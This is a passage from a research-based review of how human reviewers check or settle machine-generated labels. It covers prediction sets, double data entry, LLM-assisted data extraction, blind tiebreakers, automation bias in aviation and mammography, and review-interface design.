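When a conflict does reach a reviewer, the simplest remedy is to offer more choices than the two competing labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged labels that were probably wrong, and people compared each existing label with the one the algorithm preferred. They could choose either label, "both" or "neither".

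Reviewers can answer "Both" when a photograph shows two objects, such as a dog and a ball. Answering "Neither" keeps a wrong label out of the data when both suggestions are wrong, but someone still has to label the item or remove it. Hurried reviewers can also use these answers to avoid a difficult choice, and a project would need items with known labels to find out how often that happens.

The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten test sets. This is a minimum because people checked only the labels that the algorithm had flagged. If the algorithm's model had learned the same mistake as the original labellers, the algorithm would not have flagged the label.

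### Lists built to contain the right label

A prediction set goes further by listing as many labels as it takes to include the right one at a stated rate, such as 95% of the time. It needs only one model and a collection of items with known labels that the model has not seen. To build one, a developer:

1. has the model give every possible label a probability for each of these items
2. ranks the labels for each item and adds up their probabilities from the top, stopping at the right label
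3. finds the threshold that 95% of these totals do not exceed
4. lists the labels for each new item from the most probable down, until their total reaches the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and the model assigns probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10 to three terrier breeds. The running totals are 0.60, 0.85 and 0.95, so the list contains all three. If the first breed had a probability of 0.97, the list would contain only that breed. A reviewer can therefore judge how uncertain the model is from the length of the list. Two conflicting labels also form a short list, but nobody has set the rate at which it contains the right label.

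*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) tested prediction sets on 600 people. Participants labelled 16 photographs each, choosing from ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They saw no predictions, the model's top prediction, its top ten or a prediction set, and could always search for a different label. The model correctly labelled 82.5% of ordinary photographs, but the researchers made most of the test photographs unlike its training data by adding heavy blur, snow or frost.

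Sets of labels did not help with easy photographs. When easy photographs were distorted, people were right about 90% of the time with the top prediction, 86% with the top ten and 80% with a set, even though every display contained the right label. For difficult ordinary photographs, accuracy was 74% when the sets averaged 8 labels and 53% when they averaged about 52.

The sets were most useful for photographs that were both difficult and distorted. The table divides these photographs into those with shorter sets, averaging 30 labels, and those with longer sets, averaging 91.

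| What people saw | Right label shown, shorter sets | Accuracy, shorter sets | Right label shown, longer sets | Accuracy, longer sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No predictions | – | 24% | – | 52% |
| Top prediction | 0% | 17% | 10% | 41% |
| Top ten | 60% | 36% | 20% | 30% |
| Prediction set | 90% | 45% | 90% | 51% |

The prediction sets included the right label nine times out of ten, but people who saw them chose it only about half the time. For photographs with longer sets, they did no better than people who saw no predictions, while those who saw the top prediction or the top ten did worse. Misleading suggestions can therefore be worse than none, and a list that contains the right answer may only avoid that harm.

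The sets' 90% success rate on difficult distorted photographs was partly luck. The stated rate holds only if new items resemble those the developer used to set the threshold, and distorted photographs do not. Zhang and colleagues report rates nearer 80% on other samples of distorted photographs.

They also cite an experiment in which people who could choose only from the set tended to do better than people who could choose any of 16 labels, provided the model's probabilities were reliable. But restricting the choice is safe only if the set nearly always contains the right label. Two conflicting outputs don't guarantee that, so reviewers choosing between them may still need a "neither" button.

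The assurance also depends on the accuracy of the labels used to set the threshold. If people produced those labels by accepting a model's suggestions, the threshold would ensure that the list usually contained the label they had accepted, whether or not it was right.

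## Comparing independent judgements instead of checking one

Verification, pairwise choice and prediction sets all show reviewers a model's answer before they decide. In another arrangement, two people, or a person and a model, label the same item without seeing each other's label, and a computer compares the two. Someone looks at the item again only if the labels differ. If a person enters "positive" for a film review and a model enters "negative", the computer flags the mismatch.

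Comparing independent judgements reveals an error whenever the labels differ, whereas verification relies on the reviewer noticing it. Errors shared by both labels still go undetected, as they do when two models agree, and a person has to do the whole task instead of checking finished work.

### Typing data twice

Research assistants have long used this method, called double entry, to copy paper forms into a computer. They type every form twice, and the computer marks where the two versions differ. In visual checking, they instead type each form once and compare the screen with the paper by eye.

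In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 students to enter 30 data sheets each, using double entry, visual checking or single entry with no check. Students who checked by eye left about 30 times as many errors as those who typed everything twice, and did not do significantly better than those who checked nothing. An earlier analysis of the same three methods, in which 215 students each had about 1,260 values to enter, reports the scale of the errors and the time each method took.

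| Method | Errors left per student | Share of values wrong | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed once | 11.6 | 0.9% | 31 |
| Typed once, then checked by eye | 10.2 | 0.8% | 37 |
| Typed twice | 0.4 | 0.03% | 48 |

These students were checking their own typing. Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, came closer to label review by asking 412 students to correct 20 sheets that the researchers had already entered with deliberate errors. Double entry was again clearly the most accurate method. When students using it made mistakes, they had made the two versions match each other instead of the original sheet, and sometimes added new errors. Barchard and colleagues suggest giving the mismatches to a new person. A labeller who settles a conflict by comparing two labels, without rereading the text, could make the same mistake.

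Removing errors does not always change a study's conclusions. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* describes four trials of a drug against parasitic worms, in which double entry removed errors but had little effect on estimates of how common infection was or how well the drug worked.

Typing is also an unusually favourable case because most typing errors are random slips, so the same one rarely happens twice in the same place. In labelling, a person and a model can both misread the same sarcastic sentence, and two people can misunderstand the guidelines in the same way.

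### Extracting results from medical trials

Medical researchers who combine the results of earlier trials must find the relevant figures in each paper, which takes judgement. The standard advice is that two people should do this separately and then settle their differences by discussion or with a third person's help. It takes less work for one person to extract the data and a second to verify it.

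In *Comparison of single versus double data extraction*, Buscemi, Vandermeer and colleagues planned to compare verification with separate extraction on 30 trials of melatonin for sleep disorders. They published the results in 2006. Four people worked in two pairs and rotated roles. Verification produced about 22% more errors than separate extraction but took 36% less time, saving 49 minutes on average. When the researchers combined the trials' results, the two methods gave almost the same answers.

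Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017) found no other comparison of the two methods for their review, *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*. They call the evidence for the standard advice weak and suggest saving double extraction for critical items, such as a trial's main outcomes. In their own review, one person extracted the data and another verified it.

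A later randomised trial, in which 26 pairs of people used both methods, found a much smaller difference. About 16% of items were wrong after verification and 15% after separate extraction, while verification took roughly an hour less per article.

Separate extraction can also leave many errors. In *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024), 100 postgraduate students extracted figures on side effects from medical trials and then cross-checked their work. The error rate, counted by trial, fell from about 60–65% to 40–45%.

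Independence therefore has a very large benefit for typing, but a modest or very small one for extraction. Labelling is more like extraction, because many labelling errors come from misunderstanding the item or the instructions. However, all these experiments compared people with people, and a model might make different mistakes from a second person.

### A language model in one of the roles

Recent trials of language models in data extraction have mostly tested verification. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025), people verified data extracted by three versions of Claude, the newest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while other people extracted the same data without AI. Across 9,341 items from 63 studies, the verified AI data were 91.0% accurate and the human-only data 89.0%. Major errors were about equally common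 (2.5% and 2.7%), and using Claude saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

The two sets of data differed on 22.8% of items, but their error rates add up to only 20%, so at least some of the differences must have been between two acceptable answers. A project that compares independent answers by computer would also send differences like these to a person, unless it limited the answers to a fixed list.

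*A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* reports a similar result from a smaller pilot. Two researchers were right on 85% of extraction tasks when they could see a model's answers and 80% when they worked alone, and they were 27% faster with the model. Neither experiment had a group in which a person and a model extracted data separately, so neither shows whether that would have worked even better.

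A larger comparison is planned, but it will not answer that question either. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is a protocol for comparing human-only extraction with human verification of Claude Sonnet 4.6's extractions on 100 trials. An adjudicator who does not know which method produced each answer will examine only the items where the methods differ, so the study will not detect errors that both methods make.

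Other researchers have proposed using the model as an independent second extractor because it saves time. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, the model took 3.5 hours to do a job that took people about 25 to 30 hours. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* suggests that one person and one AI tool should extract data separately and a second person should reconcile the results. It measured the accuracy of the tools (roughly 89% to 92%) but not of the whole procedure.

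*Adherence to ecological momentary assessment studies in children and adolescents with psychopathology*, a review of 130 studies, used Elicit, a commercial tool based on language models, as the second coder for 63 of them. When Elicit and the human coder differed, the human coder usually decided which answer was right. This saved a second person 30 to 60 minutes per study, but the person deciding had already given one of the two answers.

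*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) applied a similar idea to existing labels that mark invented statements in AI-written text. Two people relabelled up to 100 items on which the original label, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not all agree, without seeing each other's answers. They then discussed any differences with all the labels in front of them. If they still disagreed, the final label was the majority of the five, two of which came from the models being tested.

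### A person, an AI and a blind tiebreaker

The fullest evidence on independent judgements by people and AI comes from Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*. They studied a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and an AI system judge a case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing either answer, and that judgement is final.

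With two possible answers, the result is the same as a majority vote among two people and the AI, but the second person votes only when the first person and the AI disagree. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, found that the procedure was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote among people alone, with 28% to 44% fewer human judgements.

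In the newer paper, Berger and colleagues compared the procedure with AI advice, where one person sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision. They used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes, predicting rearrest, and labelling beer and book reviews as positive or negative.

The researchers simulated the procedure rather than having anyone act as a tiebreaker. For each case, they took the AI's answer and every possible pair of people who had judged the case unaided, worked out what the procedure would have decided, and averaged the results. They then compared this with the accuracy of people who had received the AI's advice.

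The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 5.27. The smallest gain, for beer reviews, was too small to matter in practice. The first person and the AI disagreed in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset (one passage in the paper gives the lower figure as 22%). The procedure therefore averaged 1.2 to 1.5 people per case, compared with one for AI advice.

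### Calculating the procedure's accuracy

Suppose that each person is right with probability p<sub>H</sub>, the AI is right with probability p<sub>AI</sub>, and all their errors are independent. Berger and colleagues then give

accuracy = p<sub>H</sub>p<sub>AI</sub> + p<sub>H</sub>(1 − p<sub>AI</sub>)p<sub>H</sub> + (1 − p<sub>H</sub>)p<sub>AI</sub>p<sub>H</sub>

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where only the first person is right and the tiebreaker agrees with them, and the third covers cases where only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees with it.

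If people and the AI each label film reviews correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, then out of 1,000 reviews the first person and the AI are both right on 640 and both wrong on 40. Nobody rechecks these 680. They disagree on the other 320, and the tiebreaker labels 80% of those correctly, or 256. The final labels are right for 640 + 256 = 896 reviews, so accuracy rises from 80% to 89.6%.

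The procedure can also make labels less accurate than the AI's own. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, the formula gives 86.8%, because two people who both disagree with the AI overrule it. The procedure improves on the AI only if two people who agree are right more often than the AI is. Under the same assumptions, two people who agree are right 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84%, of the time, so an AI with higher accuracy than that would do better without them.

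### How tiebreakers and advised people settled disagreements

Averaged over the ten datasets, the AI was right and the first person wrong in 21% of cases, and the reverse was true in 13%. When only the AI was right, people who received its answer as advice adopted it 34% of the time, while tiebreakers independently gave the same answer as the AI 71% of the time. When only the first person was right, people who received the AI's advice kept their answer 80% of the time, while tiebreakers rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time.

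The table applies these rates to 1,000 cases and adds the simple rule of always taking the AI's answer.

| How the disagreement is settled | AI right (210 cases) | AI wrong (130 cases) | Settled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advised person decides | 71 | 104 | 175 |
| A blind tiebreaker decides | 149 | 61 | 210 |
| The AI's answer always stands | 210 | 0 | 210 |

Tiebreakers settled 35 more cases correctly than advised people did, which accounts for most of the 4.45-point gain. On average, though, they did no better than the AI's answer alone. The procedure was more accurate than the AI in some datasets and less accurate in others.

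The tiebreakers' errors were also not independent of the AI's. Tiebreakers were 71% accurate when the AI was right but only 47% accurate when it was wrong, whereas the two rates would have been equal if the errors were independent. The formula therefore probably overstates what the procedure can achieve.

### Persistence in a first answer

People who received AI advice kept their own answer in about 71% of disagreements, although the AI was right in about 62% of them. They would have done better to switch to the AI's answer every time. They were slightly able to tell good advice from bad (a sensitivity of about 0.4), but they were too reluctant to accept advice. A reviewer who commits to an answer before seeing the model's may therefore be anchored more by their own answer than by the model's.

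The figures for persistence are less solid than those for accuracy. In four of the ten datasets, advised people gave no answer before seeing the advice, so Berger and colleagues estimated how often they adopted it by comparing them with a separate unaided group. Where everyone in that group gave the same answer as the AI, the researchers recorded an adoption rate of zero, although nobody had an opposing answer to give up. Including those zeros in the average overstates persistence.

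The other six datasets recorded each person's judgement with and without advice, and they show the same general pattern. Commitment to an earlier judgement is only one possible reason for it. Doctors in the two colonoscopy datasets saw the AI's advice at least two weeks after their first diagnosis, and some may have repeated that diagnosis because the video looked the same to them the second time.

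A comparison with people who saw the model's answer first would help separate these explanations. The original rearrest experiment included such a group, but Berger and colleagues used only the people who answered before seeing the prediction. For that dataset, their result shows that a blind tiebreaker is better than advice given after a first answer, but not how it compares with ordinary verification.

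### When the tiebreaker is weak

The procedure depends on people who can do the task unaided. In the datasets that allowed the comparison, Berger and colleagues divided people into three groups by their accuracy without AI. Pairing someone with a tiebreaker from the top group gave results 6 to 17 points more accurate than giving that person AI advice. With a tiebreaker from the bottom group, the results were 1 to 3 points less accurate than with advice. Since most cases never reach the tiebreaker, a project could reserve its best people for that role.

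The procedure's clearest failures came from a task in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Unaided people were right 51% of the time, and the AI was right 87% of the time. The procedure was 6.7 points more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answer, but 6 points less accurate than people who were also told how accurate the AI was. This implies that telling people the AI's accuracy made them about 13 points more accurate. The procedure was also less accurate than people who saw the AI's answer with example reviews or a display of influential words.

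These failures come from a wider test that compared the procedure with AI advice accompanied by explanations or other extra information. The procedure was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in 2 and less accurate in 3. Three of the 11 successes are less impressive because the people in those comparisons saw only highlighted words or example reviews, not the AI's answer.

Real tiebreakers might also behave differently from simulated ones. The simulated tiebreaks came from people who were working through ordinary cases and did not know that anyone disagreed about them. A real tiebreaker would know that every case was disputed, and might take more care or grow tired of constant hard cases. The simulation also did not test how well people choose when they see both answers, as reviewers do when two models disagree.

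The AI's mistakes can still enter the final data when people judge independently. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was 12 points less accurate than people advised by the AI and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. The AI's wrong answer becomes final if just one of the two people makes the same mistake. Testing the AI against these labels would therefore inflate its score, as it would with reviewed suggestions, even though nobody had seen the AI's answers.

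## Designing the review interface

A project that shows reviewers a model's answers has to decide when to show them, what to show beside them, how to display conflicts and how to keep reviewers careful. Few experiments have tested these choices on labelling. Most of the evidence comes from aviation, medicine and general research on AI advice.

### When the suggestion appears

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute four flights around bad weather. They assigned ten pilots at random to each of three versions of a planning tool:

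- pilots sketched a route on a map, and the computer worked out fuel and arrival time
- pilots could also ask the computer for a route that met limits on turbulence and rain
- the computer also proposed a route as soon as the pilot opened the case

On the third flight, the computer proposed a poor route. It treated the weather forecast as certain and sent the aircraft between two severe thunderstorms that might have merged. One of the ten pilots who could only sketch chose this route, compared with three who could ask for a route and four who saw it automatically. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a report on the same research, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design led four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The difference is between four pilots and one, which could easily be chance.

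The first flight gives firmer evidence that the suggestion changed decisions. Nine of the ten pilots in each group with computer-generated routes flew the computer's route, but only two of the ten who sketched chose it. Six of the sketchers stayed further from the storm in case the forecast was wrong. But all of these routes were reasonable, so this result does not show that the suggestion did harm.

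Nine of the ten pilots who were automatically shown the computer's poor route also worked out a route in another direction. Several rejected the better, western route because of turbulence near its end, then accepted the computer's route without questioning the forecast. Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation for why pilots accepted the poor route. Pilots who sketched routes had to zoom in on each leg, where they could see how close the storm was. A labelling tool might have a similar effect if reviewers had to mark the words that supported their label, though this experiment did not test labelling.

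Withholding the suggestion also led some pilots to choose worse routes. On the second flight, four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes went south into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. Of the 20 pilots with computer-generated routes, 19 chose the better northern direction. On the third flight, one sketcher went so far around the storm that the route needed 24% more fuel than the sensible alternative.

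*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (1997) reports results from 27 flight dispatchers and 30 pilots. It concludes that an early recommendation affects both how people assess the situation and which option they choose.

### Wrong prompts in mammography

In mammography experiments, researchers can check people's decisions against known diagnoses. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues studied a program that marks areas of a breast X-ray that might show cancer (*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, 2004). Twenty UK readers examined 60 cases, half of them cancers, with the program's marks. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the program missed 20 of the 30 cancers.

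The readers caught only 52% of the cancers. To find out whether the cases were just difficult, the researchers had 19 other readers examine them without the program, and this group caught 68%. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

| Type of case | With the program | Without the program |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
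| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, some marks | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Readers with the program were less inclined to recall a woman for further tests, whether or not she had cancer. They seem to have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. In signal detection terms, they needed more evidence to recall an unmarked case, and their sensitivity on those cases was lower, at about 0.7 compared with 1.1 without the program.

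The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they added the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Greater skill is unlikely to explain the second group's success, since it had 6 radiologists and the first had 12. Six of the cancers may have been invisible on the X-rays, but the groups' results still differed without them (61% versus 73%).

The readers' trust was also understandable. They had used the program in an earlier trial, in which it missed about a third of the cancers instead of two thirds. That trial found no significant effect on readers' average performance. Because an average can hide help on some cases and harm on others, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) developed a method for separating the two and applied it to the trial in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*.

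The researchers had told readers to examine each X-ray before looking at the program's output, but this did not prevent anchoring. When a reviewer's judgement needs to be independent, the labelling tool should record it before displaying the suggestion.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggested categories, which are similar to labels, from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

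Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so some of those errors might have occurred without one. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* did include readings without AI. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 cases normal on their own and 7 of 30 with the AI. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 normal both times. Expertise may therefore protect people from wrong suggestions in some tasks, but the experiment had only nine readers.

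### Making reviewers think first

Cognitive forcing functions are steps that interrupt a quick decision and make a person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and having to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. A labelling tool could make reviewers choose a label before seeing the suggestion, delay the suggestion by a few seconds, hide it behind a button, or ask reviewers why it might be wrong.

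In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), steps of this kind reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did. They helped most among people who enjoy demanding thought. But people tended to perform better with the systems they trusted and liked less, and they often found the most effective steps frustrating. Paid reviewers who dislike a step may also get around it, for example by entering a random first answer to reveal the suggestion.

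A forcing step can also increase under-reliance. People who received AI advice in Berger and colleagues' datasets already kept their own answers too often, and hiding second opinions behind a button raised under-reliance in the film-review experiment. The more accurate the model, the more a forcing step has to reduce over-reliance to offset the added under-reliance.

Judging first is therefore easiest to justify where the model is likely to be wrong, such as on items where its confidence is low or another model gives a different label. Unlike a delay, it also produces unaided labels, which a project can use to test the model or to measure how often suggestions change reviewers' minds.

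A delay is easier to add but guarantees less, since a reviewer can spend ten seconds looking at something else. The interface can also offer help only where the reviewer is already looking. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* describes a workstation that shows a computer finding only when the reader clicks on that part of the image. The text equivalent would let a reviewer select a sentence and ask how the model interpreted it. This avoids directing the reviewer's attention, but it cannot point out a passage the reviewer has overlooked.

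### Pre-filled fields and confidence labels

The interface can enter a suggestion in the form or show it beside an empty field. Pre-highlighted themes produced the most unanimous agreement with GPT-4 in the New York experiment, and reviewers of company reports accepted more suggestions when rejecting one meant typing a correction. With an empty field, accepting and rejecting take similar effort. This adds little time per item, but one extra second on each of 100,000 items adds up to about 28 hours.

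Showing the model's confidence is a common proposal. Dratsch recommends it in the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), along with explaining how the system reasons and making users feel accountable. The mammography experiment tested none of these measures.

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence labels on 184 people solving 20 logic puzzles. Participants chose one of five answers, then saw a simulated AI's advice, labelled "high", "medium" or "low" confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on half of the puzzles. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the advice when the AI's confidence matched its correctness (high when right, low when wrong), and by 2 points when the two were mismatched.

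Participants whose first answer was wrong mostly switched to the AI's correct advice when it came with high confidence, and mostly kept their wrong answer when it came with low confidence. They were also more likely to abandon a right answer when wrong advice came with high confidence.

The experiment does not compare two systems, although Fregosi and colleagues describe it as a comparison of calibrated and miscalibrated confidence. Even a well-calibrated model makes confident errors, since it is wrong on 10% of the labels to which it gives 90% confidence, so a real reviewer would meet both kinds of case. The puzzles also differed between the two conditions and came in a fixed order. Nobody received advice without a confidence label, so the experiment cannot show whether displaying confidence is better than hiding it.

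Before showing reviewers confidence scores, a project should check the scores on items with independently established labels. If only 70% of the suggestions marked "90% confident" are right, the project should correct the scores or leave them out.

### Marking where the model is unsure

A single confidence score can show reviewers which items to examine but not which part of an item. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific cue. A model had drawn boxes around vehicles and people in street photographs, and 120 online workers adjusted the boxes to fit. Half of the workers saw ordinary boxes, and the others saw boxes with borders that ranged from blue, where the model's confidence in the box's position was high, to red, where it was low.

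The researchers scored each box by its overlap with a corrected one, where 100% is a perfect match. The model's boxes averaged 86.9%. Workers raised this to 88.3% without colours and 89.0% with them, so the colours increased their improvement by about half. Workers were also 7.2% faster with the colours, taking 24.8 seconds per image instead of 26.7. The evidence that colours improved speed is weaker than the evidence that they improved the boxes, and the boxes improved mostly in the harder images.

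The colours led workers to adjust the model's low-confidence boxes more often than its high-confidence ones, reversing the pattern seen without the colours.

As with an unmarked mammogram, the danger is that people may read a blue border as approval. Workers who saw the colours edited the blue boxes less, which saves time if the model's estimates are sound but otherwise leaves errors in place. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues recommend bringing some low-uncertainty boxes back for explicit review and monitoring how often people correct them.

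The object categories were fixed, so the experiment concerns positions, not labels. A text-labelling tool could highlight the sentence that makes a model's choice between "positive" and "negative" uncertain, but whether this would help is unknown. Highlighting might lead reviewers to skip the rest of the text.

### Displaying a conflict

When two models disagree, designers have several ways to make the display fair. The evidence for each is uneven.

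| Design choice | Most relevant evidence | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random left-right order | The first of two anchors had more influence on numerical estimates | Analogy |
| Hidden model names | The stated source of second opinions on film reviews made no detectable difference | Experiment on labels, but no benefit found |
| Equal length and format | Debate experiments gave judges similar amounts to read in each format | Analogy |
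| Quotations beside each answer | People answered questions about long stories best with quotations, and arguments added nothing | Experiments on a related task |
| A "neither" answer | Reviewers found no acceptable label for about one in eight ImageNet photographs they checked | Observation, with no comparison of forms |

Randomising the order of the two labels takes almost no effort and removes any advantage a model gets from its position. Suppose reviewers have no real preference in 300 conflicts and pick the left-hand label 60% of the time. If one model's label is always on the left, reviewers choose it in 180 of those conflicts, compared with about 150 if the order is random. Randomising does not make the undecided reviewers more accurate. If the tool records the order, the project can also measure how strongly position affects choices.

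Hiding names should stop reviewers from siding with a brand they like, but it can also hide useful information, such as the accuracy figure that seemed to help people judging hotel reviews. If one model wins most conflicts on a test sample, a project could keep the names hidden and show each model's record. Reviewers may then defer to the better model, and if they always do, their review adds nothing.

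Making the two explanations the same length prevents one from looking better supported just because it is longer. But cutting them to fit may remove the detail that decides the case. Quotations partly avoid this problem because reviewers can check them against the item, but a quotation chosen to support a wrong label can also mislead.

Layton and colleagues similarly suggested that a computer show pilots the best routes both north and south of a storm, so that the pilots would have to examine the weather to choose. They did not test the idea, and they warned that people might fixate on the displayed routes and miss a better one. A labelling form can reduce this risk with a "neither" button and a search box, provided reviewers use them.

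When there are only two possible labels, most of these choices are unnecessary, because a reviewer who sees both labels learns only that the models disagree. The tool can show the text without labels and use the reviewer's answer to settle the conflict.

### Keeping reviewers alert when errors are rare

People tend to miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it matters for label review because good models make few errors.

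Carelessness is only one possible cause. The table uses the earlier formula for the best criterion and assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. It also assumes a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2, who is much better at judging labels than the reviewer in the earlier examples.

| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions rejected |
|---|---|---|
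| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 54% | 2% |
| 1% | 90% | under 0.1% |

This reviewer never gets tired or bored but still misses most errors when they are rare, because rejecting more suggestions would introduce more errors than it fixed. Telling such a reviewer to concentrate would not help. Experiments in which half the suggestions are wrong may therefore understate over-reliance in ordinary projects, where errors are rarer.

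Computer prompts do not reliably reduce misses. *The message matters*, a paper on searches for rare cancers, describes earlier findings that prompts reduce misses when they mark the right place but cause more misses than unaided search when they don't.

One remedy is to plant errors among the suggestions. Suppose a model labels 1,000 items and gets 50 wrong. The project adds 50 items whose correct labels it already knows and gives them wrong suggestions. Reviewers then have 5% more items to review, and the share of wrong suggestions rises from 5% to about 10%. If reviewers catch 30 of the planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 60%. If they also correct 30 of the model's own errors, the model probably made about 50, of which about 20 remain.

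These estimates are rough. With 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 46% to 74%. The measured rate will also be too high if the planted errors are too obvious, such as "negative" beside a glowing film review. Real mistakes that the model made on independently labelled items work better. Reviewers who expect traps may also reject more correct suggestions, so the project needs to measure under-reliance as well.

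Reviewers probably also need to know which errors they missed. In the experiment on company reports, which apparently gave no feedback, early errors did not make people noticeably more careful. Alberdi and colleagues' readers also had trouble judging the program. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial, and five found its marks more useful than before.

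Some items skip review because two models agree on the label, and planted errors cannot reveal mistakes in these items. To estimate how many of the agreed labels are wrong, a project can have people label a random sample of the items without seeing the models' answers. This corrects only the errors in the sample. If 17 of 200 sampled labels are wrong, the error rate among agreed labels is probably between 5% and 12%, and the project may decide to review more of them. If none of 300 is wrong, the rate is probably below about 1%.

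### Supporting people who judge without suggestions

In *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, Laura Dietz argues that people checking a language model's grades for long AI-written texts should not see those grades first, because they tend to approve them. If developers then use the approved grades as examples for the model, the errors feed back into the system that the review was meant to correct. However, hiding the model's answer is not always enough to get a good human label.

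Dietz also objects to the usual alternative, in which people grade everything unaided. This removes the anchor and makes the labels independent of the model, but people must turn a long response and a complex set of criteria into a single number. They may overlook relevant information or interpret the criteria differently. Dietz cites 2024 research in which people changed their criteria as they graded, partly because of the particular outputs they saw. Their labels may therefore be inconsistent with one another.

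In the proposed solution, people decide which pieces of information a good answer must contain, and a language model searches the responses for them. For a question about a medicine, a pharmacist might list the dose, the dangerous interactions and the symptoms that require a doctor. The model would then find the passages that mention each one.

This lets the expert decide what matters, and the model's output is easier to check than an overall grade. But the matches are also machine-made labels, and a reviewer who verifies them could anchor on them instead of on a grade. Dietz offers no experiment comparing the accuracy of the resulting grades with that of unaided ones. The objection is also weak for simple tasks, since someone who labels a short film review as positive or negative hardly needs such help.

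Projects can also help reviewers without revealing a suggested label, by providing definitions, examples of each category or relevant source passages. Si and colleagues' experiment provided Wikipedia passages, which took people longer to read than a single explanation.

### Choosing a format for three jobs

Suppose a developer needs a test set of 500 labelled film reviews to compare several models. The labellers should see no model suggestions, because accepting a model's wrong suggestion would inflate that model's score. Two people can label each review separately, and a third who hasn't seen their labels can settle disagreements. If each person is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, this takes about 1,160 judgements and gives labels that are roughly 90% accurate. Replacing one of the first two people with a model would save 500 human judgements, but some of the model's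 errors would end up in the test labels. If the task were to grade long answers, the labellers should first agree on a list of what each answer must contain.

Suppose a company has 100,000 customer comments to label as positive or negative, and a model that is right 95% of the time. Accepting every label leaves 5,000 errors. If people verify every label, but accept 60% of the wrong ones and reject 2% of the right ones, the labels still contain 4,900 errors after 100,000 decisions.

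Adding a second, equally accurate model makes better use of reviewers' time. If the two models share half their errors, they disagree on 5,000 comments. Reviewers who label those comments without seeing the models' answers and are right 70% of the time leave 1,500 errors. The 2,500 errors that the models share bring the total to 4,000. The company gets better labels, and reviewers make only a twentieth as many decisions. If reviewers also label 500 of the agreed comments blind, they should find about 13 of the shared errors, which is enough to estimate roughly how many remain.

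If the reviewers settle only half of the conflicts correctly, 5,000 errors remain and the company gains nothing by paying them. It should therefore first test them on conflicts with known answers.

**Expert labels with many categories.** Suppose botanists must identify plants in photographs from a list of 300 species. Few people can remember 300 species, so botanists working unaided may miss the right one, but a single suggestion may mislead even an expert. When two models disagree, the tool can show both species in random order, with reference pictures and distinguishing features. It should also offer "neither" and a search box. If neither model is right in a sixth of the conflicts, as in the earlier example based on HELM, a form without those options would force about 167 wrong labels in every 1,000 conflicts.

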